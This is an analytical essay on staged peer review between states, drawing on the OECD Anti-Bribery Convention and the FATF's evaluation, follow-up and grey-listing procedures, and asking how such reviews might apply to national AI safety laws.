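# Staged peer review as a means of holding states to international AI commitments

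## What a staged peer review is, and why states fall behind

In a staged peer review, governments that have accepted the same standard examine one another's compliance with it and raise the pressure, step by step, on any that miss a deadline. The best-known reviews cover money laundering, the bribery of foreign officials, corruption and the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Governments have not set one up for AI safety.

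Pagani's *Peer Review*, a study of practice at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), defines peer review as the systematic examination and assessment of one state's performance by other states. Pagani describes its aim as helping the reviewed state make better policy and meet agreed standards, without penalties. OECD members, mostly rich market economies, have long reviewed each other in this way on subjects from economic policy to environmental protection. The OECD stresses that they do so as equals, since every member undergoes the same review, and adds that a review's recommendations can help a government win support at home for difficult measures.

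Governments may change policy after a peer review because they learn from the comparison, or because they give way to pressure from their peers and the public (Conzelmann 2023, *Peer reviews*). The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 governments founded in 1989 to fight money laundering, relies much more on pressure than on learning. Assessors from other jurisdictions rate a country's laws and results, and the FATF publishes lists of the countries that fall short.

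### The working parts

A staged peer review has seven parts: a standard, a deadline, reviewers, a report, follow-up, escalation and release. The OECD's Anti-Bribery Convention, whose parties commit to making it a crime to bribe foreign officials, illustrates most of them.

The standard is a text precise enough for outsiders to judge whether a state meets it. The deadline is the date by which the state must meet it, and without one nobody can show that a state is late. A lagging state is one that accepted a commitment but missed the deadline or failed to meet the standard.

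The reviewers are other parties to the same agreement. According to the OECD (2024), two countries lead each examination under the Convention, and the examined country has a say in which two. They choose the experts, send a questionnaire, and in the current round spend two to four days in the country meeting magistrates, police, tax officials, companies and civil society groups. They then draft a report with the OECD's staff. The examined country may comment on the draft and insist that the final version include its views in full, but it cannot stop the whole group from adopting the report, a rule the OECD calls "consensus minus one". The OECD publishes the final report.

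Early reviews under the Convention covered only whether a country's legal texts matched the agreed standard. This is technical compliance, which means that the required laws and institutions exist on paper. Later rounds moved on to effectiveness, meaning enforcement and its results. A country can do well on one and badly on the other.

Follow-up is the reporting that a state owes until it has corrected the faults. In the Convention's third round of reviews, each country owed a written report within 24 months, and the group could also demand an oral one within 12 months on particular points. Many procedures add an action plan, a dated list of corrections that the lagging state agrees with the reviewing body. If the state does not make the corrections, the group moves up an escalation ladder, a fixed order of increasingly severe responses called rungs. Release is the set of conditions on which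 the group ends the pressure. A government that does not know these conditions has little reason to start on the corrections.

### How it differs from self-reporting, inspection and courts

Under self-reporting, each state describes its own conduct and nobody inspects it. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on ozone-depleting chemicals, requires its parties to report how much of those chemicals they consume each year. Four years after governments signed it, only about half of the parties had fully met this duty (Chayes and Chayes 1993, *On Compliance*).

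For an inspection, an international agency sends trained staff who work for no single government. When inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency and the United Nations went into Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War, they found that its nuclear weapons programme had drawn on suppliers in the United States and West Germany. Such a discovery requires technical equipment and access to sites, and a few days of meetings with officials would be unlikely to produce it.

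A court can bind states, as the European Court of Justice does when it rules on whether a member state has broken European law. *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?* (Downs, Rocke and Barsoom, 1996) cites research showing that member states strengthened the Court's power to monitor and punish breaches as their integration deepened. States seldom agree to give a court this kind of power. A peer review asks less of them, because the reviewers are governments that will later be reviewed themselves. This gives the reviewers practical knowledge of the work and an interest in equal treatment, but also a reason to go easy on each other.

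### Why states fall behind

Some governments cannot do what they promised. The parties to the Montreal Protocol convened a group of experts on the missing reports, and the group concluded that most of the states that had not reported were developing countries without the technical knowledge to collect the data. Chayes and Chayes explain why this problem is so common. A ban on atmospheric nuclear tests binds only governments, and any government can refrain from testing. A pollution treaty is formally a promise between states, but it is meant to change what power stations and drivers do, so each state has to pass a law, write detailed regulations, hire competent people and pay for enforcement. Rich countries also fail at this, as the Western supplies to Iraq showed.

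Other governments could comply but face opposition at home. Downs and colleagues give examples from the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the trade treaty that preceded the World Trade Organization, such as American sugar quotas, Japanese restrictions on beef and citrus, and European oilseed subsidies. Ministers mostly knew what their partners expected, but they also knew that the industries concerned would reward protection more than voters would punish it. On this account, political leaders even prefer weak penalties in their treaties, which prevent constant breaches but still allow one when it would help them in an election.

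Other governments fall behind because they benefit from it. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s limited the size of warships, and its parties cheated. The United States converted two battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of nearly 36,000 tons, though the treaty allowed 33,000. A Japanese cruiser and an Italian one each exceeded their announced size by 20 per cent. Neither confusion over the text nor a lack of skill can explain these ships. A state that misses a deadline while its rivals meet theirs benefits in the same way, for as long as the others hold back.

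A state may miss a deadline because its ministry lacks staff, because its minister is fighting an industry lobby, or because the government has calculated that delay is worth it. These cases look alike from outside, since in each the date passes and the law is missing. A government also tends to plead incapacity whatever its real reason, because its peers forgive that excuse most easily. Much of a review's value therefore lies in finding out which reason applies. Advisers and money will help in the first case, and outside criticism may strengthen the minister in the second, but neither will move a government that has chosen to delay.

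### Help or penalties

Chayes and Chayes hold that calculated breaches are rare. They assume that states generally tend to keep their agreements, and they acknowledge that they chose this assumption because it is useful and that nobody could confirm it by counting. In its support, they argue that recalculating every commitment takes resources, that states negotiate treaties to suit their interests, and that officials feel obliged to keep them. They attribute most apparent breaches to ambiguous treaty language, limited capacity, or the time that large social and economic changes take. They allow for exceptions, such as states that joined human rights treaties with no serious intention of abiding by them.

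Their recommendations follow from this. Disputes over meaning need a procedure to settle them, weak states need technical and financial help, and all states need to see what the others are doing. They combine these measures in a process they call jawboning. The lagging state has to give reasons for its conduct, and other states test those reasons in one forum after another. This separates the good excuses from the bad, until a government with no excuse left must either conform or openly defy the rule.

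The main example is a radar that the Soviet Union built near Krasnoyarsk, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. The country's 1972 missile defence treaty with the United States allowed early-warning radars only along the edge of its territory. Moscow said the station tracked objects in space. American officials disputed this for years without leaving the treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the breach and agreed to eliminate the radar. The case supports persistence, but it is weaker evidence for persuasion alone, because Washington had also made progress on future arms agreements depend on Moscow's response.

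Downs and colleagues accept that compliance is generally high but reject the conclusion that the managerial school, as they call this approach, draws from it. They compare its reasoning to that of a school board member who learns that orchestras make few mistakes even after a 75 per cent cut in rehearsals, and concludes that rehearsals are useless. The orchestras may have switched to easier music. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they avoid those they expect to break. The useful measure is a treaty's depth, meaning how far it requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. By that measure the Montreal Protocol looked less impressive in the 1990s. Downs and colleagues cite economists who found that its limits largely put in writing cuts that the polluting countries were already prepared to make.

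To show why depth calls for penalties, they model two countries that would each charge a 100 per cent tariff if they had no treaty. The deeper the cut they agree on, the more either can gain by cheating for one round, and this temptation grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. Suppose that the other country answers by suspending the treaty for T rounds. In simplified form, the treaty then holds only if

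g ≤ b(δ + δ² + … + δ^T)

where g is the extra gain from one round of cheating, b is what the treaty is worth to the cheat in each round, and δ is the weight a country gives to the next round relative to the present one. With δ at 0.95, a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5 per cent needs a suspension of two rounds. Even permanent suspension cannot support a cut deeper than about 37 per cent. The figures depend on payoffs that the authors chose for illustration, but the relation between depth and penalty does not depend on these particular numbers. The condition also sets the size of the penalty. It has to cost the cheat at least what cheating brought in, whether or not that matches the harm done to others.

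The two sides also disagree about why tankers began to comply with oil pollution rules. From 1954 an international treaty limited how much oil a tanker could discharge at sea, but captains ignored it and discharged between three and thirty times the legal amount. In 1978 governments changed the rule to require separate ballast tanks on new tankers, and compliance came close to 100 per cent. Chayes and Chayes stress that port authorities could easily check for a tank, whereas nobody could watch a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues point out that the new rules also let ports detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. Because both changes happened at once, we can't tell from this case which one raised compliance. The case does suggest that a penalty works better when the breach is easy to see.

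Downs and colleagues have the stronger argument on the narrower point about evidence, since one cannot conclude from a high compliance rate that penalties are unnecessary without knowing how much the states promised. Their own case for enforcement is weaker. They call their measure of depth crude, and they present their examples of cheating as counterexamples, not as typical cases. They also concede that some deep arms reductions around the end of the Cold War came with little provision for enforcement, though they doubt how deep these were because the Soviet system was collapsing. They grant that new technology, shifting prices and changing ideas have done more for compliance than dispute settlement and enforcement combined.

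### The regulatory pyramid

A design that uses both approaches came from the study of business regulation. In 1992 Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite proposed that regulators arrange their responses in a pyramid instead of trusting or punishing firms by default. Braithwaite (2005) summarises the pyramid in *Responsive Regulation and Developing Economics*. The regulator starts at the base with dialogue, however serious the breach, unless there are compelling reasons not to. If dialogue fails, the regulator reluctantly moves to modest penalties, then to harsher ones, and at the top takes away the firm's ability to do harm, for instance by revoking its licence. When the firm reforms, the regulator moves back down.

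Each level suits a different kind of offender. Dialogue works on people who want to obey the law, penalties work on those who calculate whether obeying is in their interest, and incapacitation is for those who, through incompetence or irrationality, respond to neither. The regulator does not need to know in advance which kind it faces, because the failure of one response is evidence that the next is needed. Starting low takes few resources, and it makes later coercion look fair, which makes people readier to comply. Above all, the levels depend on each other. Braithwaite argues in *Responsive regulation* that firms at the base have a motive to cooperate when they can see that regulators are able to escalate.

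An escalation ladder for states applies this pyramid to governments, with the methods of Chayes and Chayes on the lower rungs and the penalties of Downs and colleagues on the upper ones. Nobody can revoke a state's licence to govern, so the top rung has to be something else, such as exclusion from the group or from a benefit its members enjoy. Peer reviewers should also look for incompetence first, whereas Braithwaite's regulator often discovers it last, after penalties have failed. With a questionnaire and a visit, they can find a missing budget or an empty office long before anyone considers sanctions.

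The condition that Downs and colleagues set still applies. If the final penalty in a staged review is smaller than what a state gains by delay, the review will hold only states that meant to comply anyway. The penalty must also outweigh what a state gains during the earlier stages, because a government that delays for advantage keeps benefiting while its peers talk.

### The question for AI

Peer reviewers could check whether a state has passed an AI safety law more easily than whether it applies the law. They can compare a statute with a standard, and the date it takes effect is public. To judge application, they would have to find out whether the regulator employs people able to examine frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, whether it has used its powers, and what developers changed as a result. Much of that evidence would be in company files, and the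 OECD does not require a country to disclose legally protected information during a visit. All three reasons for lagging could apply: a government may lack specialists, face resistance from its own developers, or postpone a law in the hope that its companies will pull ahead. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review from the Institute for Law & AI, covers forty-nine proposals for international bodies and treats the enforcement of standards or restrictions as one of seven institutional models. But a staged peer review starts from a standard with a deadline, and the international declarations on AI safety that governments have signed so far set no deadlines.

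## How peers evaluate a country

A mutual evaluation, the FATF's form of peer review, takes more than a year and produces 51 ratings. The FATF evaluates its own members. Regional bodies, such as the Asia/Pacific Group on Money Laundering (APG) and the Council of Europe's committee MONEYVAL, evaluate most of the other countries in a network of more than 200 jurisdictions. The FATF adopted its current procedures in 2022 and began a fifth round of evaluations under them in 2024. The steps and timings below come from the October 2024 edition, FATF (2024). The FATF last amended the procedures in June 2026, according to their web page, FATF (2022), so some details may have changed.

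### Choosing assessors and preparing the visit

The FATF's fifth round of evaluations runs for six years. The FATF decides the order of countries based on the time since each country's last evaluation, its risk of money laundering, and the size of its economy and financial sector. Ideally, five to eleven years pass between a country's evaluations. The plenary, the meeting where all members take the formal decisions, is held three times a year and normally handles two or three reports each time.

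Members volunteer experts, and the FATF's president normally confirms a team of five or six at least seven months before the visit. The team needs at least one legal, one financial and one law enforcement specialist, all of whom have passed a training course. The FATF also considers whether they know the country's type of legal system and can work in the language of the evaluation. It then tells the country who is on the team, whereas under the Anti-Bribery Convention the examined country has a say in the choice. Three reviewers from other countries check the FATF team's work during the evaluation.

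The burden is on the country to show that it complies. Seven months before the visit, it submits a completed questionnaire on every rule that has changed since its last evaluation. The assessors mark each criterion as met, mostly met, partly met or not met. They send the country a first draft of this legal analysis about five months before the visit and a second, with provisional ratings, three months before. The country has three weeks to comment on each draft. Where neither its own rules nor the FATF's standard has changed, the earlier analysis usually carries over.

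Meanwhile the team decides which areas to examine most closely. The FATF asks other governments how well the country has cooperated with them, and the country may respond to their answers. If the proceeds of tax crime are a large risk, for example, the assessors can ask foreign tax authorities about their dealings with the country. About four months before the visit, the country submits its evidence of results, such as statistics and case studies, and the assessors reply with provisional findings and further questions.

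The visit takes 13 to 16 working days, compared with two to four for the OECD's. Nine or ten of those days go to meetings with public authorities and businesses. The assessors can meet companies without a government official present if they fear that the official would stop people from speaking openly. They agree on provisional ratings in the last two or three days and give officials a written summary of the main findings before leaving.

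### Drafts, disputes and adoption

At least 29 weeks normally pass between the visit and the plenary. The assessors write a first draft of the full report in about five weeks, and the country has four weeks to respond. The assessors then revise the draft and should explain which of the country's evidence they used, which they left out and why. The second draft also goes to the reviewers, who check whether the analysis supports the ratings and agrees with earlier FATF decisions. The reviewers cannot change the report, but the assessors have to respond to their substantive comments.

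If the country still disputes a rating, it meets the assessors in person at least nine weeks before the plenary. All members receive the revised draft six weeks before the plenary and have two weeks to comment. The chairs of a working group then select the points for debate, usually five and at most seven, and the plenary spends three or four hours on the country. The plenary can direct changes to the text only by consensus, whether the country wants a better rating or another delegation finds the rating too generous. This gives the assessors' draft a strong advantage in any dispute.

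After adoption, the FATF circulates the report again, and its members and partner bodies have two weeks to object to serious errors. The FATF considers an objection only if at least two of them raise it. The FATF should ordinarily publish the report within six weeks of adoption, but publication has taken longer so far. The plenary adopted the reports on Canada and Türkiye in June 2026, and the FATF planned to publish them in September or October (FATF, 2026). The country also receives a roadmap of priority corrections, which it must complete within three years or face escalation.

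### Two scores

Technical compliance covers the FATF's 40 Recommendations, its standard for laws and institutions. According to the Institute for Financial Integrity's *Understanding the FATF* (2026), a country is compliant with a Recommendation if it has no shortcomings, largely compliant if its shortcomings are minor, partially compliant if they are moderate and non-compliant if they are major.

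Effectiveness covers 11 Immediate Outcomes, which are results that a working system should produce. One is that the authorities investigate money laundering, prosecute offenders and impose penalties that deter others. Another is that criminals permanently lose their proceeds. Assessors rate effectiveness on each outcome as high if the country achieves it to a very large extent, substantial if to a large extent, moderate if to some extent, and low if hardly at all. Casual readers may misunderstand "moderate", which is the second-lowest rating and means that the country needs major improvements.

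Effectiveness is harder to judge than technical compliance. Whether a country prosecutes enough money launderers, for example, depends on how much laundering goes on there, which cases the police choose to pursue, and what the assessor regards as enough. Assessors therefore have to judge the results against the country's risks.

The FATF has assessed both a country's laws and their effectiveness since its fourth round, for which it adopted procedures in 2013, according to FATF's *Mutual Evaluations*. It added effectiveness because a government could get full marks in a review of legal texts alone by passing laws it never uses. In 2021, for example, a MONEYVAL follow-up rated Malta neither non-compliant nor partially compliant on any Recommendation. The FATF then voted to put Malta on its grey list, the public list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, as BusinessNow.mt's *FATF sets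 new standards for more timely, effective assessments* recounts. Malta's laws had already passed review, so the FATF's remaining concern was presumably how the authorities applied them.

### Belgium and Malaysia

Belgium and Malaysia were the first FATF members to go through the fifth round of evaluations. Assessors visited Belgium in January and February 2025, the plenary adopted the report in October, and the FATF published it on 16 December. The report was 309 pages long, although FATF guidance says it should be no more than 100, plus a legal annex of up to 60.

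Belgium's rules were rated more highly than their effectiveness. The FATF concluded in *Belgium's measures to counter money laundering, terrorist financing and proliferation financing* (2025) that reforms since 2015 had brought the country's system largely into line with the Recommendations. According to *FATF Gives Belgium Mixed Review* (2025), by ACAMS, an association of anti-money-laundering specialists, Belgium was compliant or largely compliant with 33 of the 40 Recommendations but only moderately effective on nine of the 11 outcomes. It was rated "substantial" on the other two, the use of financial intelligence and the prosecution of terrorist financing. The AMLP Forum's *FATF's 2025 mutual evaluation of Belgium* lists weaknesses that legislation alone would not fix: investigators and prosecutors lacked resources, supervision was uneven, the authorities made little use of sanctions,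 and data on companies' real owners had gaps.

Ten years earlier, FATF's *Belgium's measures to combat money laundering and terrorist financing* (2015) gave the country four substantial ratings. Belgium has since lost two of them, for understanding its risks and for cooperating with other countries. The lower ratings don't necessarily mean that Belgium became worse at either, because the FATF revised its method in 2022 and now puts more emphasis on results, so the same performance might earn a lower rating today. We can't tell from the ratings alone how much of the drop comes from Belgium's performance and how much from the new method.

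The gap between law and results was even wider in Malaysia, which the FATF evaluated jointly with the APG. After reforms, Malaysia was at least largely compliant with all 40 Recommendations, according to FinTech Global's *Malaysia's AML reforms under the FATF spotlight in 2025* (2025). But APG's *Publication Mutual Evaluation Report Malaysia* (2025) describes difficulty in turning money laundering investigations into prosecutions and convictions. Malaysia's roadmap therefore requires it to show a sustained increase in both within three years.

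### The OECD's reviews without grades

The OECD Working Group on Bribery, which runs the reviews under the Anti-Bribery Convention, ends its reports with recommendations and a list of issues to follow up, but gives no ratings. Each new phase of reviews covers the weaknesses found in earlier phases. The fourth, which began in 2016, also covers changes in national law and problems common to the whole group.

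Under the OECD's (2023) guide for this phase, examiners adapt the review to the country. They leave out minor matters that caused no trouble in earlier phases, and they point out good practice as well as faults. The Working Group takes equal treatment to mean equitable treatment in line with each country's circumstances, not identical treatment. Its members discuss the draft in three readings, with separate sessions in between, before they adopt it.

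Governments have less to argue over when a review gives no grades. If a country has never prosecuted a company for foreign bribery, the group can concentrate on that instead of placing the country on a scale. The drawback is that outsiders cannot easily rank countries or follow one country over time. The FATF's ratings allow both comparisons, but they also give governments a stronger reason to lobby for a better mark.

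### Where evaluations go wrong

FATF assessors count only laws in force by the last day of their visit. They may mention a bill in the report, but it does not affect the ratings. This rule sensibly denies credit for promises, but it also gives a government, which knows the rough date of the visit well in advance, a reason to rush a law into force before the assessors leave. The assessors then have to give technical credit for a law that nobody has tested. FinTech Global reports that the FATF upgraded Malaysia on two Recommendations about the transparency of companies and trusts, although some of the measures behind the upgrades were too recent for their effects to be fully judged. The 2025 evaluation rated Malaysia only moderate on the matching effectiveness outcome. The effectiveness score thus offsets some of the technical credit given to new laws.

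**Uneven ratings.** The FATF publishes countries' ratings side by side in its *Consolidated assessment ratings*. The table gives ratings on the first six effectiveness outcomes for seven countries whose reports came out between December 2025 and May 2026. "Other businesses" means non-financial ones such as lawyers and estate agents.

| Country | Risk and coordination | International cooperation | Financial sector | Other businesses | Company ownership | Financial intelligence |
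|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria | moderate | moderate | substantial | moderate | high | moderate |
| Belgium | moderate | moderate | moderate | moderate | moderate | substantial |
| Italy | substantial | substantial | substantial | moderate | moderate | substantial |
| Latvia | high | substantial | substantial | moderate | high | high |
| Malaysia | substantial | moderate | substantial | moderate | moderate | substantial |
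| Serbia | substantial | substantial | substantial | moderate | substantial | moderate |
| Singapore | substantial | substantial | substantial | substantial | moderate | substantial |

Latvia has three of the four high ratings. MONEYVAL, the regional body that evaluated it, gave Serbia none, which suggests that MONEYVAL is not generous to every country. Six of the seven countries received "moderate" for non-financial businesses, so different teams can reach the same result. These ratings don't show whether Latvia is better than Singapore at preventing the misuse of companies or only had a more lenient team. To find out, the FATF would need two teams to rate the same country independently, but its reviewers comment on a draft that the first team has written. The check after adoption covers only errors serious enough to harm the credibility of the FATF's evaluations as a whole.

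Assessors are scarce. The FATF debates two or three reports at each of its three plenaries a year, which takes roughly 30 to 54 assessors, as well as reviewers. An assessor serves for about fourteen months, from joining the team to the plenary debate. The FATF has had to set each member a compulsory minimum contribution, and any member that has not met it by June 2031 will have to pay for the staff it failed to provide. Peer review of AI safety laws would probably face the same shortage, because it would need specialists whom national regulators are also trying to hire.

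**Time between evaluations.** Belgium went ten years between its two evaluations. A six-year cycle should shorten the gap, but a rating can still become outdated before the next evaluation. If a country's performance drops significantly, for instance because a court strikes down part of its law, the plenary can demand a new report. But someone has to notice the decline first, and a neglected enforcement office is harder to spot from abroad than a repealed law.

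Michael Levi, Peter Reuter and Terence Halliday argued in 2018 that the data cannot show whether money laundering falls. Launderers hide what they do, so nobody has a reliable total to compare from one year to the next. If convictions rise, the police may have improved or there may be more launderers to catch.

The newer method partly addresses this problem. Assessors look at what the authorities actually did, judge it against the country's risks and set corrections that a later review can check. This is much better evidence than a list of statutes and is enough to show whether a government is using the powers it promised to create. But it measures the work of police, courts and supervisors, so the amount of laundering remains unknown. Malaysia could meet its target of more convictions while laundering grew faster than the courts could deal with it.

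## How the Financial Action Task Force escalates after a missed deadline

Belgium and Malaysia have until about October 2028 to finish the corrections on their roadmaps. The consequences of missing such a date depend on how poor a country's ratings were at the start. Countries with good ratings go into regular follow-up and report on their own progress, while those with weaker ratings go into enhanced follow-up, where experts from other governments check that progress. The FATF refers the weakest to its International Co-operation Review Group (ICRG), which prepares decisions on the grey list and on the black list of high-risk jurisdictions, against which the FATF calls on others to take protective measures.

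Like the evaluation steps, the thresholds and time limits below come from the October 2024 edition of the FATF's procedures, so the June 2026 amendments may have changed some of them.

### Regular and enhanced follow-up

Regular follow-up, the default, involves little scrutiny. Three years after the plenary adopts an evaluation, the country sends in its own assessment of its corrections. The other members receive the document, but nobody analyses the country's claims about effectiveness. Experts do examine any claim that a law now meets a Recommendation, because the plenary must approve any better technical rating. If the country admits that it has not finished, the plenary can order a fuller report for experts to analyse.

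A country enters enhanced follow-up if it meets any one test in the table's middle column, and is referred to the ICRG if it meets any one test in the right-hand column. The six core Recommendations require countries to criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, freeze terrorists' assets, and make banks check their customers, keep records and report suspicious transactions.

| Ratings | Enhanced follow-up | Referral to the ICRG |
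|---|---|---|
| All 40 Recommendations | at least 5 partially compliant, or 1 non-compliant | at least 15 partially compliant or non-compliant |
| The six core Recommendations | at least 1 partially compliant | at least 3 partially compliant or non-compliant |
| The 11 effectiveness outcomes | at least 6 moderate, or 1 low | at least 6 low, or at least 9 moderate or low with 2 or more of them low |

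Belgium's nine moderate ratings are enough for enhanced follow-up. If the assessors had rated two of those nine outcomes low, the FATF would have had to refer Belgium to the ICRG.

In enhanced follow-up, the country must submit its evidence at least eight months before the plenary that will consider it, so in practice it has a little over two years to act. Normally, only laws in force by the submission date count. Experts from other countries then rate each correction as fully, largely, partly or not addressed. A rating of "largely addressed", which means that only minor improvements are still needed, is enough to pass. Members usually approve the experts' report in writing, but they debate it if the experts find the corrections incomplete or if at least two other countries' delegations dispute the analysis.

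When corrections are still outstanding, the FATF applies enhanced measures. Within six months a delegation visits the country to meet ministers and judge whether the government is committed to reform. If the delegation finds no such commitment, or if the country still has not finished when it next reports, the FATF issues a formal statement that the member does not sufficiently comply. The FATF can also recommend action to other members, and the plenary can ask the president to raise the possibility of suspending or withdrawing the country's membership. Russia was suspended after its invasion of Ukraine, not because of a failed review. The country under review can end the measures at any point by showing that it has at least largely completed every correction, which an expert checks before the plenary decides.

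A member in enhanced follow-up that does nothing can go more than three years before the FATF issues a statement against it. Until then, it faces a critical report and uncomfortable meetings.

### Referral and the observation year

The timetable for the weakest countries is much shorter. The FATF has also widened the group it refers by lowering the technical threshold from 20 poor ratings, the figure in its earlier rules (*High-risk and other monitored jurisdictions*), to 15. The thresholds for effectiveness have not changed.

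Some countries reach the ICRG without a poor evaluation. Any delegation with direct and specific knowledge of a serious problem can nominate a country, for example because its government keeps refusing to help foreign investigators or has weakened its laws since its evaluation. The FATF also refers countries that stay outside its network or hold back publication of their reports, since a government could otherwise stay off the lists by avoiding review.

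A country that the FATF refers because of its ratings first gets an observation period, generally of 12 months. For FATF members it begins when the plenary adopts the evaluation, and for other countries when the FATF adopts their roadmap. During this period the country works on its roadmap with the body that evaluated it, and the FATF does not put it on a public list. A nominated country gets no observation period.

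Afterwards a Joint Group, a regional panel within the ICRG, examines the country's corrections, concentrating on the effectiveness outcomes rated low or moderate and on the six core Recommendations. If it finds the corrections at least largely complete, it proposes to end the process, and the country leaves without being listed. According to *"Black and grey" lists*, a page from Madagascar's financial intelligence unit, SAMIFIN, the FATF had reviewed 137 jurisdictions by October 2024 and publicly identified 112 of them, so at most 25 had avoided a listing.

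### Priority for richer countries and larger financial sectors

The ICRG actively reviews only some of the countries that fail the rating tests. It gives priority to FATF members, countries that the World Bank classes as high-income (unless they have two banks or fewer), and countries with more than $10 billion in broad money, which is roughly the cash and bank deposits in an economy. A priority country can be listed after a single year.

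The FATF does not rely on its rating thresholds alone, because weak controls in a large financial centre put more of the world's money at risk. The thresholds alone would also lead to the referral of nearly all the poorest countries. Assessors rated 84 per cent of the outcomes they examined in the least developed countries as low, FATF president Giles Thomson said in The Tribune's *FATF removes Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, DR Congo, Monaco from Grey List*. That averages about nine low ratings out of 11 per country, and six are enough for referral.

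Countries below the priority threshold go into a pool. Their regional bodies monitor them under enhanced follow-up, and the FATF's staff prepare a paper on their risks for each plenary. The ICRG can start an active review of any of them at any time. It can also leave one of the least developed countries in the pool despite a larger financial sector, if its members agree that the country poses no significant risk. Otherwise, the country normally gets two years of observation instead of one. The Tribune's *FATF countries agree on global action against evolving financial crime threats* (2026) reports that the plenary also agreed in October 2026 to introduce tailored assessments for low-capacity countries.

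These rules give rich countries more attention, but only if their ratings are already poor. A large financial centre with ratings just above the referral thresholds stays in ordinary follow-up, however much money passes through it. The FATF has still put wealthy countries on its grey list, including Monaco in June 2024, according to NEWS.MC's *Is Monaco still on the FATF grey list?* (2026), and Kuwait in February 2026, according to FATF (2026).

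### The action plan and the grey list

If the country hasn't finished its corrections by the end of the observation year, the Joint Group consults it and writes an action plan, a revised roadmap with a deadline for each item. The FATF then seeks a commitment to the plan from the country's political leaders. Once the plenary has adopted the plan, the FATF publicly names the country as a jurisdiction under increased monitoring, which places it on the grey list. A grey-listed country has therefore committed to fixing the problems it failed to correct in time. If a government refuses to commit, the FATF escalates further.

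Bolivia made its commitment in June 2025. A year later, according to FATF (2026), it still had to make special investigative techniques available in money laundering cases; supervise estate agents, lawyers and accountants according to risk; punish breaches of the rules on disclosing companies' owners; and increase investigations and prosecutions. A new law could deal with the investigative techniques, but the other items require sustained action by officials.

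Countries on the list normally report at every second plenary, about every eight months. Those without an immediate deadline can put off a report, as Kuwait and Papua New Guinea did in June 2026. A country that misses the deadlines for most of its items must report at every plenary.

About a year after the commitment, the ICRG considers the country's overall progress. It may find the progress insufficient if the government has stopped cooperating or if most items in its action plan are not at least largely complete by their deadlines. A cooperative country can therefore be late on up to half of its items without meeting the formal test for the next stage of escalation.

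To leave the list, a country has to complete the whole plan and pass a visit by at least five people from the Joint Group process. The visit normally lasts two days, much less than in a full evaluation. The visitors meet a minister, the authorities and private firms to check that the reforms are working and that the government means to keep them. The ICRG considers their findings at its next meeting, and the plenary makes the final decision. Experts from countries that have left the list often help other countries, including in mutual evaluations (FATF, 2025).

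As with an evaluation report, the plenary can change a Joint Group's agreed proposal only by consensus. If members cannot agree at any level, the country's status does not change. Deadlock therefore protects a country that is not yet on the grey list, but it can also keep a country on the list when that country believes it has earned removal.

### South Africa, 2021 to 2025

The FATF plenary adopted its evaluation of South Africa in June 2021. South Africa amended several of its laws in December 2022, but the FATF still put it on the grey list on 24 February 2023, in an announcement that Politicsweb reprinted. The action plan covered eight areas, in which South Africa had to:

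- request legal help from other countries more often, to support investigations and confiscations;
- supervise non-financial businesses according to risk, and make sure that all supervisors impose penalties that deter;
- give the authorities quick access to accurate information on who owns companies and trusts, and punish companies that break the ownership rules;
- have the police and other investigators ask for financial intelligence more often;
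- investigate and prosecute more cases of complex money laundering and of terrorist financing;
- seize and confiscate the proceeds of a wider range of crimes;
- update its assessment of terrorist financing risks and base a national strategy on it;
- apply financial sanctions against terrorists effectively, and find people and groups in South Africa who qualify for them.

Three of these items, on legal help, financial intelligence and prosecutions, called for a sustained increase, which a government can show only if the numbers keep rising over several reporting periods. This partly explains why changes to the law were not enough to avoid the listing, and why the next stage took so long.

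The FATF removed South Africa from its grey list on 24 October 2025, together with Burkina Faso, Mozambique and Nigeria (FATF, *grey list*, 2025). South Africa had been listed 20 months after its evaluation and stayed on the list for 32 months, 52 months in all. Under the current rules, observation starts on the day the evaluation is adopted, so a country in South Africa's position could be listed after about 16 months instead of 20.

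Other countries have left the list sooner. Monaco spent 28 months on it. Côte d'Ivoire spent 24, from October 2024 to October 2026, according to allAfrica's *Côte d'Ivoire Exits Fatf Grey List After Financial Reforms* (2026). The FATF decided in June 2026 that Côte d'Ivoire's plan was substantially complete, so the visit and the final decision took the last four months.

### Both lists after October 2026

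After the June 2026 plenary, at which the FATF added Bosnia and Herzegovina and Iraq and removed Algeria and Namibia, the grey list had 22 jurisdictions. On 30 October the FATF removed Bulgaria, Côte d'Ivoire, the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Monaco. It added none, according to National Law Review's *FATF Removes Four Countries from Its Grey List* (2026), which leaves 18:

- in Africa, Angola, Cameroon, Kenya and South Sudan;
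- in Asia and the Pacific, Laos, Nepal, Papua New Guinea and Vietnam;
- in the Middle East, Iraq, Kuwait, Lebanon, Syria and Yemen;
- in Europe, Bosnia and Herzegovina;
- in Latin America and the Caribbean, Bolivia, Haiti, Venezuela and the British Virgin Islands.

The black list still has three: Iran, North Korea and Myanmar.

Vietnam is the country closest to escalation. The FATF expressed significant concern about its pace and will consider next steps if it sees no tangible improvement by February 2027. *FATF removes Bulgaria, Congo, Ivory Coast and Monaco from 'grey list'* (Ghosh and Strohecker, 2026) describes this as putting Vietnam on notice. The procedures don't list such a warning as a separate step, but it gives a slow government a deadline and a last chance to avoid the black list.

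By October 2024, the FATF had publicly identified 112 jurisdictions, and 85 of them, about three in four, had made the necessary reforms and left the process. The FATF regards this record as proof that listing works. However, the FATF itself decides when a reform is sufficient, and it is unclear from the figure how many countries would have reformed anyway or whether the reforms lasted.

### The black list and countermeasures

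A country moves beyond the grey list if its leaders refuse to commit to an action plan or if it makes too little progress on one. If the plenary reaches consensus, the FATF then issues a separate statement asking members to have their banks apply enhanced due diligence, a blanket request it does not make for grey-listed countries. Enhanced due diligence means extra checks, in proportion to the risk, on customers and transactions connected with the country.

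If the country still does not respond, the FATF may call on governments to take countermeasures that go beyond extra checks, such as refusing to let the country's banks open branches on their territory or restricting financial transactions with it. The procedures set no fixed interval between the two calls, so the plenary decides how long to wait.

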